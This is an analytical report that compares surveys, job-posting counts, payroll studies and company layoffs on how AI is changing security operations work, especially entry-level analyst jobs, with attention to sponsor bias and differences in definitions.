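The four surveys asked questions that are too different to compare the sizes of the gaps, and all four were sponsored by companies that sell security software. But the senior group gave the more positive answer in every survey, even though the surveys used two polling firms and divided respondents in several ways, so the September gap is unlikely to be the result of one unusual sample.

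Part of the gap between executives and staff could come from company size rather than from executives misjudging their own teams. A firm with 20,000 employees has many more security managers and analysts than a firm with 1,000, but not many more top executives. The executives in a survey may therefore come from smaller companies, on average, than the staff do. In September, people at the largest companies were half as likely as those at midsize ones to report a big rise in satisfaction, so this difference could make executives look more enthusiastic even if executives and staff at the same company agreed. Swimlane could check this by polling executives and staff from the same SOCs.

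## Other surveys of security staff and employers

In 2025 and 2026, other organizations surveyed security staff and employers about AI. Their questions on satisfaction, jobs and skills overlap with Swimlane's but rarely match them exactly, so two figures that seem to conflict may both be right.

Several of the surveys' sponsors earn money by training or certifying security staff. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, which sells courses, of 444 people who work in security operations, with a separate questionnaire for 69 senior executives. SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, also surveyed 947 security leaders and human resources staff for *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, surveyed 856 people who use AI at work for *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026). Its latest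 annual workforce study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), covers 16,029 people. Another professional body, ISACA (2025), asked about hiring and retention.

Security companies sponsored other surveys. *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap* (Mushegian, 2026) presents the results of a survey by Barracuda, where Mushegian is chief information officer. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents survey results for Prophet Security, which sells an AI SOC agent. A skills shortage helps sell courses and certificates, and overwork helps sell automation, so all of these sponsors have a commercial interest in the results.

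| Survey | Published | Who answered | What the sponsor asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, workforce study | December 2025 | 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers | Satisfaction, staffing, use of AI tools |
| SANS and GIAC, workforce report | March 2026 | 947 security leaders and HR staff | How AI affects teams and roles |
| Crowley, for SANS | June 2026 | 444 SOC staff and managers, plus 69 executives | Whether AI is a defined part of the SOC's work |
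| ISC2, AI survey | July 2026 | 856 security professionals who use AI | Effects on time, stress, learning and entry-level roles |
| Kohgadai, for Prophet Security | August 2026 | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Use of AI and time saved |
| Mushegian, for Barracuda | October 2026 | 2,000 mid- and senior-level decision-makers | Whether AI has affected headcount |

### Satisfaction, stress and opinions of the tools

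The closest match to Swimlane's question about satisfaction is ISC2's May 2026 question about stress. In that survey, 48% of respondents said AI had reduced their work-related stress over the past year, 32% said it had increased it, and 21% had noticed no change. ISC2's slides in *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar by the American standards agency NIST, show that only 15% reported a significant reduction.

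ISC2's result is much more mixed than Swimlane's 88%, which leaves at most 12% who could have become less satisfied. But an analyst who has moved from routine triage to higher-stakes decisions might find the job more interesting and satisfying, but also more stressful. ISC2 also surveyed people from across the profession, while roughly two-thirds of Swimlane's respondents were probably leaders, who tend to be more positive about AI.

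Checking the AI's work seems to be part of the stress. In ISC2's survey, 65% of respondents said they spent more time deciding when to trust AI recommendations, and 63% said they spent more time reviewing AI output. Among those whose stress had risen, 76% spent more time deciding when to trust AI, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. Since most people in both groups spent more time on this, checking alone can't explain who was stressed.

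Whether people understand what they are checking may matter more. Among those with more stress, 34% said their employer often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, compared with 23% of those with less stress. Half of all respondents said their organization holds a human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation turns out badly. An analyst who has to close the invoice email without seeing which checks the agent ran could still be blamed for the stolen password.

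AI is only one influence on how security staff feel about their jobs. An analyst can credit AI with improving the job and still dislike it because of the pay. ISC2's annual studies measure overall job satisfaction, which fell from 74% in 2022 to 66% in 2024, according to BetaNews' *80 percent believe cybersecurity skills will be vital in AI environments*. ISC2 saw signs of improvement in 2025. AI might have helped, but budget cuts and layoffs had also stopped getting worse. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* gives ISC2's figures for 2025 as 36% of respondents reporting budget cuts and 24% reporting layoffs, each one point lower than the year before.

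The leaders and HR staff in SANS's workforce survey were more negative than Swimlane's leaders. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 61% of organizations reported that stress in their security teams had risen over two years. They most often blamed workload and understaffing, followed by tight budgets and more complex threats. Unlike ISC2, which asked how AI had affected stress, SANS asked about changes from any cause, so AI may have made the work easier for many people whose stress still rose.

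Of the technologies in the 2025 SANS SOC survey, respondents were least satisfied with AI and machine learning and most satisfied with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers for attacks (SANS, 2025). EDR ranked first again in 2026, but Crowley gives no rating for AI tools that year. SANS plans to release the anonymized responses, so others may be able to calculate one. Only about 150 people answered the questions on satisfaction with technology, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

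A low rating for the tools can be consistent with high job satisfaction, because even a mediocre agent that closes half of the harmless phishing reports saves an analyst from reading them. The tools also improved after SANS's 2025 survey, and Swimlane polled only people whose employers had adopted AI. But the low rating is a reason not to treat Swimlane's 88% as an endorsement of the products.

In Prophet's survey, 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them, according to Kohgadai. Of all teams already running AI, 72% said it had cut the time they spent investigating alerts by at least a quarter. Both results suit Prophet, which wants SOCs to buy an agent instead of building one.

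Estimates of how many SOCs use AI vary widely, mainly because the sponsors count different things. Prophet found that 40% used AI and another 56% were testing or evaluating it. Crowley found that 79% used AI, but only 36% used it in a defined workflow, in which the SOC has decided what the tools do and how people use them. The other 43% used AI without such a workflow. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a suspicious command would count toward Crowley's 79%, but a team with no other AI might well tell Prophet that it was still evaluating the technology. Crowley's 36% is close to Prophet's 40%, so the two surveys may agree on how many SOCs have made AI part of their routine.

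Crowley also asked what works best to keep SOC staff. Meaningful work came first at 26%, just ahead of career progression at 24%, with training at 16% and money at 14%. AI could make the work more meaningful by removing dull tasks, but it could also make progression harder if juniors no longer get the cases that prepare them for promotion. Staff might then leave despite higher satisfaction, and an employer who tracked only satisfaction might not expect it.

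Executives were again more positive than the people below them. In the separate questionnaire, 59% of executives said management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, compared with 32% in the main survey. With only 69 executives, the margin of error on this 27-point gap is about 12 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The report doesn't show that SANS matched executives and practitioners by employer, although Crowley writes that they were describing the same organization. At least a quarter of the 444 "practitioners" were also managers or directors, so the survey may understate the gap.

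### Planned cuts and reported cuts

In 2025 Abnormal AI reported that 96% of security leaders planned no reduction in headcount. In October 2026 Mushegian wrote that 56% of the organizations in Barracuda's survey had already had workforce reductions linked to AI. Some leaders may have changed their plans as the tools became more capable. The first figure also measures plans rather than outcomes, and Barracuda's question was broad. Pogorelec quotes it as "Has your security head count been impacted at all by AI?", so a company that had left one vacancy unfilled could truthfully answer yes.

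The 56% is also a share of organizations, not of jobs. If 100 companies each had ten security staff and 56 of the companies cut one job each, 56 of 1,000 jobs would be lost, or less than 6%. Most of Barracuda's organizations are fairly small. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI cuts entry-level cyber jobs in Australian firms*, gives their size as 100 to 2,000 employees. Many would have security teams small enough that losing one person would be noticeable and losing several would be impossible.

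Barracuda's figure is hard to reconcile with ISC2's. In 2025, 24% of ISC2's respondents reported layoffs for any reason, yet a year later more than twice that share of Barracuda's respondents reported reductions due to AI alone. Much of the gap may come from the broader word "reductions", which can include people who left and whom the company didn't replace. Layoffs may also have surged between the surveys, but that seems a less likely explanation.

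Mushegian adds that the reductions were split evenly between entry-level and more senior positions. Juniors would still have been at greater risk if there were fewer of them. For example, a team of three juniors and seven seniors that loses one of each has lost a third of its juniors but only a seventh of its seniors.

In Barracuda's survey, more Australian organizations had cut entry-level roles than senior ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Lagonsin reports that 45% had replaced or removed entry-level roles because of AI, compared with 33% for more senior roles. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) concludes that Australian firms are "far more mercenary" than others about replacing workers. But Barracuda had only 200 Australian respondents. Since 64% reported some reduction, at least 14% must have cut at both levels. If exactly 14%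 did, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. Barracuda surveyed 16 countries, and even if employers everywhere treated both levels alike, the chance of a difference this unusual in at least one country would be roughly one in five.

SANS and GIAC's headline figure is that 74% of security teams are changing their size and role structures because of AI. The survey asked how much AI had affected the team, and the most common answer was slightly (31%), followed by not at all (26%), moderately (24%), significantly (15%) and extremely (4%). SANS explains that the question measured the extent of the impact, not its direction, so the 74% would also include a team that had hired two AI specialists.

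The same report is unclear about which jobs AI has cut. In the text, SANS says "role reductions" were most common among SOC and security analysts, at 32%. The chart with the same figures shows roles where AI is "changing task composition", which could describe an analyst whose job is safe but who now checks verdicts instead of producing them. GIAC's slides in NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026) use a third wording, with 39% reporting "no role reductions yet". Without the exact question, the 32% can't be read as the share of employers that cut analysts' jobs.

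SANS also asked more directly about headcount. Respondents could choose up to three main effects of AI on their teams, and 49% chose less time on manual analysis, while 16% chose reduced headcount (18% according to the chart). Either figure probably understates how many employers had made cuts, because it leaves out those that had cut a job but thought three other effects were bigger. Barracuda's "at all" wording has the opposite bias. The share of employers that have lost some security jobs to AI could therefore be well above 18% and well below 56%.

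When SANS executives presented the results at a security conference in March, they nonetheless said AI was mostly reducing entry-level jobs, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). The printed report is more cautious, describing a change in how people build skills and "not a closure of the pipeline".

ISC2 asked about entry-level roles, and 56% of its respondents said AI had reduced the need for them over the past year, including 18% who thought the reduction was significant. Another 19% saw little or no effect, 12% saw more need, and 13% didn't know. In Swimlane's survey, at most about 21% chose a forecast that could mean fewer junior jobs. Swimlane's respondents apparently had to pick one prediction from several, while ISC2 asked about entry-level roles separately. ISC2 also asked about "need", which can fall some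 time before hiring does.

The most pessimistic forecast comes from *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their Jobs* (2026), a release about a survey by CyberEdge Group, a research and marketing firm. 80% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of security staff that organizations need, and 46% of those, or about 37% of all respondents, expected this within two years. The headline goes further than the survey question, since someone can expect the profession to shrink without expecting to lose their own job. Respondents also named a lack of skilled personnel as the biggest obstacle to good security. A year earlier, 70% of ISACA's respondents had expected demand for technical staff to rise.

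A shortage of skilled people and a surplus of beginners can exist at the same time. Only 4% of SANS's respondents said entry-level staff were the hardest to recruit, while 72% named mid-level, senior or expert staff. But in ISACA's survey, 38% said it took three to six months to fill an entry-level job, almost the same as the 39% who said so of other jobs. A vacancy with hundreds of applicants may take months to fill because someone has to read the applications, even if the employer expects to find a suitable candidate.

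These surveys are mostly about the number of jobs, whereas Swimlane's respondents were more worried about entry requirements. In the March webinar, Will Markow of the consultancy FourOne Insights argued that employers already ask for so much education and experience that new workers can't get into the field. Whatever they decide about AI, employers could stop requiring a bachelor's degree, which would enlarge the pool of entry-level candidates by 61%, according to Markow's slides in NIST's presentation.

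### New roles, training and skills

In ISC2's survey, 53% of respondents agreed that AI is creating new types of entry-level security roles, and 23% disagreed. Since 56% also said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, at least 9% must have held both views. They may have been thinking of a SOC that hires fewer people for triage but takes on a junior to review cases an AI agent has closed. ISC2 interprets the results as a sign that early-career opportunities are "not necessarily narrowing, but perhaps evolving". That interpretation gives a lot of weight to the new types of role, although no respondents said how many jobs they would provide.

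The new roles in SANS's workforce survey are less promising for beginners. Of the organizations surveyed, 34% had created or filled jobs for AI security specialists, 32% for AI security engineers, and 30% for analysts who oversee the rules for using AI. An engineer who protects AI systems from attack usually needs to know both security and machine learning, so a graduate who would once have started in Tier 1 can't simply apply for that job instead.

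Swimlane's respondents were much more likely to say AI was helping their skills than limiting them. ISC2's respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning opportunities in their workplace, with 37% saying it had and 36% saying it hadn't. The results may differ because Swimlane asked about respondents' own skills, while ISC2 asked about their workplace. An experienced analyst could be learning a lot and still notice that new recruits no longer get the easy cases.

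Over the past year, 35% of ISC2's respondents had spent less time on hands-on work because of AI, 32% had spent more, and 33% had seen no change. If AI were simply taking hands-on work away from analysts, far more people should have reported a decrease. AI may be removing routine cases and leaving more time for difficult ones, which would suit people who already know the basics. ISC2 didn't publish these answers by experience level, so the figures don't show whether juniors were overrepresented among the 35%.

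Sixty-two percent of respondents said AI had not reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% said it had. ISC2 cites this as support for education and certification, which it sells. But the result makes sense regardless of that motive, because an analyst who can't read an email header can't tell whether an AI agent has read it correctly.

In ISC2's survey, 62% of respondents were very concerned about overreliance on AI recommendations in more autonomous systems, the highest share for any concern. Only about one in five of Swimlane's respondents named it, but Swimlane asked for their single biggest worry, while ISC2 let people rate each one. ISC2 also states that 89% had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes. That figure counts everyone except the 11% who, when asked who is held accountable, said they hadn't. Some of the rest, such as the 10% who said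 accountability was unclear, may have been describing their employer's policy rather than a mistake they had seen.

Crowley worries more about analysts trusting bad tools than about the tools themselves, because most SOCs that use AI do so without a defined workflow and may have no consistent way to validate its output. By contrast, 69% of respondents to Barracuda's survey combined AI or automation with human investigation and decision-making when responding to incidents, according to Pogorelec. This requires people who can make the decisions, and 56% of organizations in the survey said they needed more expertise in incident response, decision-making under pressure and risk management. Mushegian warns that the shortage could get worse if companies automate entry-level work without giving newcomers another way to learn.

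Few employers seem well prepared to provide one. In SANS's workforce survey, 20% of organizations gave comprehensive AI security training to all staff and another 18% gave it only to security teams. The main obstacle to training in general was lack of time, cited by 60%, even though about half had named less manual analysis as a main effect of AI. Staff apparently spent most of the saved hours on other work. SANS also found that only 24% of organizations had well-defined career paths that they explained clearly to staff, and that the share that saw unclear career progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year.

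In ISC2's survey, 48% of respondents said AI had made them more optimistic about their long-term careers in security, and 27% disagreed. Optimism was more common among people whose stress had fallen because of AI (59%) than among those whose stress had risen (39%). All of them already had security jobs, though, and AI may improve the prospects of experienced staff while worsening those of beginners, because employers want people who can judge its work.

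James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, worries that the prediction that AI will replace beginners could lead to a shortage of senior staff, even if it is wrong. He argues that if people believe it, too few will learn the foundations they need to fill senior jobs later.

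## Job advertisements, payrolls and layoffs

Surveys record what people expect or remember. Job advertisements, payroll records and layoff announcements are better evidence of what employers have done, though none is a direct count of the people working in SOCs.

An advertisement shows that an employer wanted to hire, but not whether it did. One advertisement may lead to ten hires, as when a security firm staffs a night shift, or to none, if the company loses its budget. Employers also fill some jobs without advertising, for instance by moving someone from the help desk.

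Identifying relevant job advertisements takes some judgment. D3 Security's *The SOC Rebuild Index* (2026) found that 30% of the results of a search for "SOC analyst" jobs were unrelated to security operations. Most of those concerned SOC 2, a compliance standard with the same initials. The search for incident response jobs returned an advertisement for a municipal firefighter. Job titles also change, so if an employer starts calling its Tier 1 analysts "security engineers", the statistics change even though the work is the same.

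Payroll records count employees, but usually by broad occupation, and they don't show why a job disappeared. Companies often give a reason when they announce layoffs, but they choose which one.

### Senior and junior titles in the G7

The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, published a study of cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7 countries in August 2026. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) compares advertisements from October 2025 through March 2026 with those from the same months a year earlier. Employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of advertisements, up from 14.2%. The number of advertisements rose by 9.5% overall, by 65% for jobs with a senior title and by 5.9% for jobs with a junior title.

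The last of these figures is a rise in junior advertisements, which had fallen by 0.6% in the previous half-year. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) nevertheless reported the rise as a stall.

The contrast with senior titles is also less alarming than it looks, because junior advertisements grew at about the same rate as those with neither kind of title, which make up most of the total. Of every 1,000 advertisements, about 67 had a senior title, 7 had a junior one, and 926 had neither. A year earlier, the corresponding total would have been about 913, with 41 senior, 7 junior and 866 others. The others grew by about 7%, slightly faster than the junior ones. If the published shares describe the earlier year instead, the others grew by about 5.5%, slightly slower than the junior ones. In both cases, the unusual change was the jump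 in senior titles.

Some of that jump may be title inflation. The consortium acknowledges that a title is "partly a marketing choice", and an employer struggling to fill a job might call it senior to justify better pay. Required years of experience would be a more direct measure of seniority, but only some advertisements state them. The junior count must also miss many entry-level SOC jobs, because an employer can advertise a Tier 1 job simply as "SOC analyst". SOC analysts accounted for 12% of all the advertisements.

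The demand for AI skills is better evidence for the prediction, made by 37% of Swimlane's respondents, that employers would ask more of beginners. But the 28.5% figure covers jobs at every level, so the share for beginners could be higher or lower. In Cisco's own survey of security leaders, 49% said hands-on experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates. That experience may be easier to get than most, since a student can practise with an agent at home but can't get two years of real investigations there.

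In the United States, the median salary in advertisements that required AI skills was 14.9% higher than in cybersecurity advertisements generally. Employers may ask for AI skills more often in jobs that already pay well, so learning to use AI wouldn't necessarily raise an analyst's pay by that much. Several members of the consortium sell AI products or run training programs, so they benefit if workers believe that AI skills lead to higher pay.

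### The 26.4% fall in US postings

Two months later, Coker (2026) reported much worse news from the United States in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, citing the staffing firm CyberSN. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 advertisements in the first nine months of 2026. The count for the same period a year earlier was 320,210, so the number fell by 26.4%. The firm took listings from the data provider JobSpikr, removed duplicates, and sorted them by the work they described instead of by title.

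The size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| January to September | Advertisements | 2026 compared with that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | 13.8% lower |
| 2024 | 244,911 | 3.7% lower |
| 2025 | 320,210 | 26.4% lower |

The 2025 count was 31% above the 2024 count, so most of the fall reversed a single year's rise. CyberSN's researchers said they couldn't tell whether employers now want fewer security staff or 2025 was an unusual year. The counts for the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, so advertising didn't keep falling during the year.

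The fall in CyberSN's figures began before 2026. Subtracting the first nine months from each annual total leaves 93,227 advertisements for the last quarter of 2024 and 72,146 for the last quarter of 2025, a drop of 23%. January, February and March 2026 were also each below the same month of 2025. Over the same six months, from October 2025 to March 2026, the consortium found growth of 9.5% across the G7, which includes the United States.

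Growth in the other six countries probably can't account for the difference. If the United States had half of all G7 advertisements and its number fell by a fifth, advertisements in the other countries would have had to grow by almost 40% to produce the consortium's total. More likely, Indeed and JobSpikr collect different advertisements, or the researchers defined "cybersecurity" differently.

The two sources also disagree about AI. CyberSN found that only 14.6% of advertisements in 2026 mentioned AI or machine learning, slightly fewer than the 15.1% of a year earlier, though the share reached 20% in September. The consortium found that 28.5% required AI skills, but this share should be the smaller one, since an advertisement that requires AI skills should also mention AI. The consortium may have searched for a longer list of terms, or AI skills may be more common in the other countries.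 Until someone explains the difference, the consortium's doubling is weak evidence about American employers.

### Whether AI explains the fall

*US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) reports that the total number of advertisements fell by more than 84,000 from the year before. Advertisements for AI security engineers rose by 268%, but this was an increase of only around 1,750, to about 2,400.

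Advertisements also fell from 2025 in nine of the ten job categories that CyberSN tracks. Those for chief information security officers, who run a company's whole security program, fell by 38.9%, and those for penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission, fell by nearly half. AI has become good at finding weaknesses, which may have reduced demand for testers. But companies are not replacing security chiefs with software that triages alerts. In *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026), CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, offers another explanation: when a company changes its top executives, it often pauses security hiring until the new ones set their priorities.

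AI is a more plausible cause of a slower change in the same data, the decline in the share of advertisements for defense jobs. CyberSN uses this category for the engineers and analysts who run and monitor security controls. Its share fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026. The number of defense advertisements fell by about 24% over those three years, while the number of all other advertisements fell by about 5%. Within defense, advertisements for security analysts fell by 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, when the overall total barely changed.

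One would expect this if AI were reducing the need for people to watch alerts. But defense includes eleven roles, many of them outside the SOC, and a single quarter's drop for analysts could easily reverse. Companies could also have moved the work to outside providers, or to cheaper countries, which a count of US advertisements leaves out.

### Engineers, analysts and the new AI jobs

In August 2026, D3 collected more than 1,600 job advertisements, read over 1,000 of them in full with the help of AI, and kept 665 for US jobs in or close to the SOC. Engineering jobs outnumbered SOC analyst jobs by about three to one. Median advertised salaries were $125,000 for SOC analysts, $142,000 for security operations engineers, and $161,000 for detection engineers, who write the rules that raise alerts.

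D3, which sells AI software for SOCs, concludes that the market is "inverting" as employers switch from hiring people to watch a queue to hiring people to automate it. One month of advertisements can't show such a change, because the ratio might have been three to one in 2020 as well. The ratio also depends on D3's search, which included SOC engineering and architecture. D3 acknowledges that advertisements don't match hires one for one. Counting advertisements probably understates analyst jobs, because one analyst advertisement can fill a whole night shift, while one for a detection engineer usually fills a single job.

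Other results in the same report are less favorable to D3. Employers didn't mention AI in 67% of the advertisements. Only 11.4% included work such as building AI agents or checking their output. Employers named an AI SOC product in seven of the 665 advertisements, and one of those products was D3's own. They asked for hands-on AI or automation skills in 42% of advertisements for automation engineers but only 9% of those for analysts who mainly do triage.

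That last figure has two opposite readings. AI may not have reached most triage jobs yet, so employers are still hiring people to do them without it. Or the SOCs where AI does the triage may have stopped advertising for triage analysts, so the remaining ads come only from employers without AI. Comparing the same employers before and after they bought an AI agent would help show which reading is right.

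Analyst jobs now also include some engineering. In 46% of SOC analyst advertisements, employers wanted people who could write or adjust detection rules as well as respond to alerts. This makes the jobs harder for beginners to get, whether or not the advertisement mentions AI. One advertisement in D3's collection offered a "career-starting" opportunity but required seven years of experience.

7AI, which sells AI agents for security work, employs three tiers of human analysts to check the agents' investigations, with senior analysts taking escalations from junior ones. The junior role is close to the new entry-level job that some in the industry predict, but D3 found no analyst job with AI in its title outside security vendors and service providers. Shutterfly has people validate AI triage, but it assigns the task to senior analysts.

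In October the SANS Institute launched a tracker of open AI security jobs. According to *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026), it lists hundreds, including jobs coordinating AI tools in SOCs. So the roles that 41% of Swimlane's respondents expected exist, but there aren't many yet. For comparison, CyberSN's count works out to about 26,000 US cybersecurity advertisements a month. SANS's report on the tracker also shows how people in traditional security careers can move into AI specialties, which would help existing analysts more than newcomers.

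### How many advertisements are open to beginners

Estimates of the share of security jobs open to beginners differ more than tenfold. The lowest come from the consortium and the Canadian Cybersecurity Network, which found 11 junior or entry-level jobs among 728, according to EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026).

| Source | Advertisements | What counted | Share |
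|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | G7, October 2025 to March 2026 | A junior title | 0.7% |
| EconoTimes | Canada, July to September 2026 | Jobs marked junior or entry-level | 1.5% |
| D3 Security | US security operations, August 2026 | Jobs judged entry-level on a full reading | 5.9% |
| CyberSN | All US cybersecurity, January to September 2026 | Jobs classed as entry-level | 9.5% |

Much of the range must come from differences in definition, since reading the whole advertisement finds beginners' jobs that a title search would miss. The American sources roughly agree where they cover similar work. CyberSN's figure for defense alone is 7.3%, and D3's figure, from only 39 advertisements, is 5.9%, with a margin of error of nearly two points.

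CyberSN's figures also suggest that beginners may do better to look outside the SOC. Entry-level jobs made up 24.1% of advertisements in governance, risk and compliance, the work of tracking a company's risks and answering to auditors and regulators. This field had about 8,400 entry-level advertisements, compared with roughly 7,100 in defense, although defense had almost three times as many advertisements overall. Compliance has also grown from 9.4% to 14.8% of all advertisements since 2023. It may become a more common way into the profession, but someone who starts there won't learn to triage alerts.

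The American figures don't show whether entry-level jobs are becoming rarer. In the Canadian figures, junior advertisements fell from about 27 in an earlier quarter to 11. The network warns against comparing quarters because it had begun to cover more job boards. Wider coverage could lower the share of junior jobs but shouldn't by itself lower their number, so the fall may be real. The counts are so small, though, that one employer's graduate intake could account for most of it.

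D3 found that triage jobs requiring no experience survive mainly at outside security providers, staffing agencies and state governments, often at night. One provider offered $60,000 to $83,000 for 12-hour overnight shifts. D3 says large companies still hire some beginners, but increasingly as junior engineers, and gives Amazon's "Security Engineer I, Threat Hunting" as an example. Graduates who can write code may find this a better first job than Tier 1 was, but those who can't have fewer options.

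### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records avoid the problem of advertisements that lead to no hire. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known study of AI and young workers that uses payroll records. According to D3 Security's summary, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% in relative terms. In an August 2026 update, the gap was about 19%.

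"Relative" means in comparison with young workers in less exposed occupations. If a company started with 100 young workers in more exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs, and the less exposed group grew to 105, a relative decline of 13% would leave about 91 in the exposed group, and a decline of 19% would leave about 85. The exposed group could also grow and still show a relative decline if the other group grew faster.

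The 13% figure allows for shocks that affect a whole firm. If higher interest rates made a company cut all its hiring equally, the comparison wouldn't count that as an effect of AI. But some shocks affect only one kind of job within a firm. A bank that hired too many programmers during the pandemic boom might stop recruiting them while it still recruits branch staff. Higher interest rates could have a similar effect if the bank postponed software projects but kept its branches open. Since programming is also highly exposed to AI, the bank's records would look as though AI had reduced its hiring of programmers.

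There is some evidence of such overhiring. CIO Dive reports that by the end of October 2025, technology job advertisements on Indeed were almost a third below their pre-pandemic level. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes the weakness partly to overstaffing during the post-pandemic boom, and describes the sector as in "low-hire, some-fire" mode. Such a slowdown hurts beginners most, whatever its cause. If a team of 20 that normally replaces two leavers a year with graduates stops doing so for three years, it will have almost nobody under 25, even without layoffs.

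The Stanford researchers also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than helping people do it. This supports AI as the explanation, because there is no obvious reason a general hiring slump would hit those occupations harder. But the same pattern could arise by coincidence if companies had overhired most in the jobs that AI later automated.

The 13% and 19% figures pool many occupations, so they aren't estimates for security analysts, let alone those in Tier 1. D3 argues that security is mostly on the safer side of the division, because employers ask for AI skills most often in engineering jobs and least often in triage. But an employer has little reason to ask for AI skills in a job that AI is about to take over. In the same report, D3 says "the market is already deprecating" Tier 1 alert work. An agent that closes harmless alerts on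 its own looks much more like automation than help, which would put Tier 1 among the more vulnerable jobs.

To determine whether AI agents have reduced junior employment in SOCs, researchers would need payroll records that separate analysts by age and seniority, and the date each employer began using an agent. If junior employment fell only after that date, and held steady at similar employers without agents, overhiring and interest rates would be much less convincing explanations for the decline.

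### Layoffs that companies linked to AI

Deepwatch, which monitors other companies' systems for attacks, is the clearest case of a security company cutting SOC staff while citing AI. In November 2025 it laid off 60 to 80 of its roughly 250 employees. According to The National CIO Review's *Layoffs Follow Deepwatch’s Push Into AI-Led Security Operations*, many of them worked in operations and security analysis, the teams that monitor for threats and respond to incidents.

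John DiLullo, then Deepwatch's chief executive, said the company was "aligning our organization to accelerate our significant investments in AI and automation" (Gülen, 2025, *Deepwatch layoffs deepen sector trend as firms reallocate to AI*). This could mean that AI was doing the analysts' work, but it could equally mean that Deepwatch needed the money it spent on their salaries to develop AI. In that case, they would have lost their jobs even if the software couldn't yet replace them.

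TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity firm Deepwatch lays off dozens, citing move to "accelerate" AI investment* quotes a current employee who doubted that explanation, saying the company was doing something with AI, "but it sounds like bullshit". The employee may not have known the company's plans, and people who have just seen colleagues laid off rarely take a charitable view of the reason. Deepwatch has since appointed a new chief executive and says its service is moving toward an "Agentic AI SOC model" in which people still validate the AI's work.

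Arctic Wolf, another company that monitors customers' systems, laid off about 250 people in May 2026 while reorganizing around AI. Hoodline's *Eden Prairie Cyber Star Slashes 250 Jobs in High-Stakes AI Bet* (2026) reports that the cuts were in sales, product and marketing. According to Information Age, Arctic Wolf says that its AI agents now resolve 60% of customers' investigations without a person and that people working alone handle only 2%. If so, AI took over much of the analysts' work even though the announced layoffs were in other departments. The company may have given its analysts more customers or not replaced those who left, and neither would appear in a layoff announcement.

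In the same week as Arctic Wolf, the internet security company Cloudflare announced more than 1,100 job cuts to prepare for what it called "the agentic AI era". IT Channel Oxygen's *Cloudflare and Arctic Wolf attract doubters amid AI-fuelled downsizing* (2026) reports that some people doubted both companies' explanations. Cloudflare's figure covers cuts across its whole workforce, so it isn't a count of security analysts.

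CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, had cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its staff, in May 2025. It wasn't desperate for money. TechCrunch also reports a record free cash flow of $1.07 billion for the year. A commentator quoted by Burt in an article on AI and the cuts thought the focus was more on "saving money than expanding capabilities", though both were happening. Cost-cutting is still a possible motive, since companies with strong finances do it too.

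A company has good reasons to blame AI for layoffs even when something else caused them. Investors would probably rather hear that it has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers. Many security companies also sell AI, so saying it replaced their own staff advertises the product. If AI really did replace a company's analysts, the remaining staff should handle the same number of alerts without responding more slowly or missing more attacks. If the company rehires analysts a year later, or hires them in a cheaper country, AI was probably not the main reason for the layoffs.

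Some companies have moved analysts to other work instead. Kyu Kwak, the security chief at the education company Pearson, said in the consortium's May 2026 webinar that people were moving from operational roles such as SOC analyst into leading product development, but he gave no numbers. In one of the advertisements D3 collected, Zoom asks SOC analysts to help build a system that triages alerts automatically, and offers them a path into automation engineering. Experienced analysts can make that move because they already know what good triage looks like. Zoom will still have to decide whom to hire after they move and the system takes over triage.

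## Experiments and working records: speed, accuracy and missed errors

Only about a third of Swimlane's respondents said AI saved them time on triage, but 92% were confident they could spot its mistakes. Researchers can test both beliefs by timing analysts with and without AI and by slipping wrong advice into their work. Companies that sell the AI ran or supported the two largest recent trials, and the detailed results are more informative than the headline findings.

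### Timed trials

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, had 148 people with SOC or incident response experience investigate two alerts. It randomly assigned them to use an AI agent from Dropzone AI or to work by hand. The first alert was about unauthorized access to files in Amazon's cloud, and the second was about a run of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. People using the agent finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster than those working by hand.

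Dropzone AI's description of the study as "independent" is too strong, because the company supported the project and is a corporate member of the Alliance. The Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

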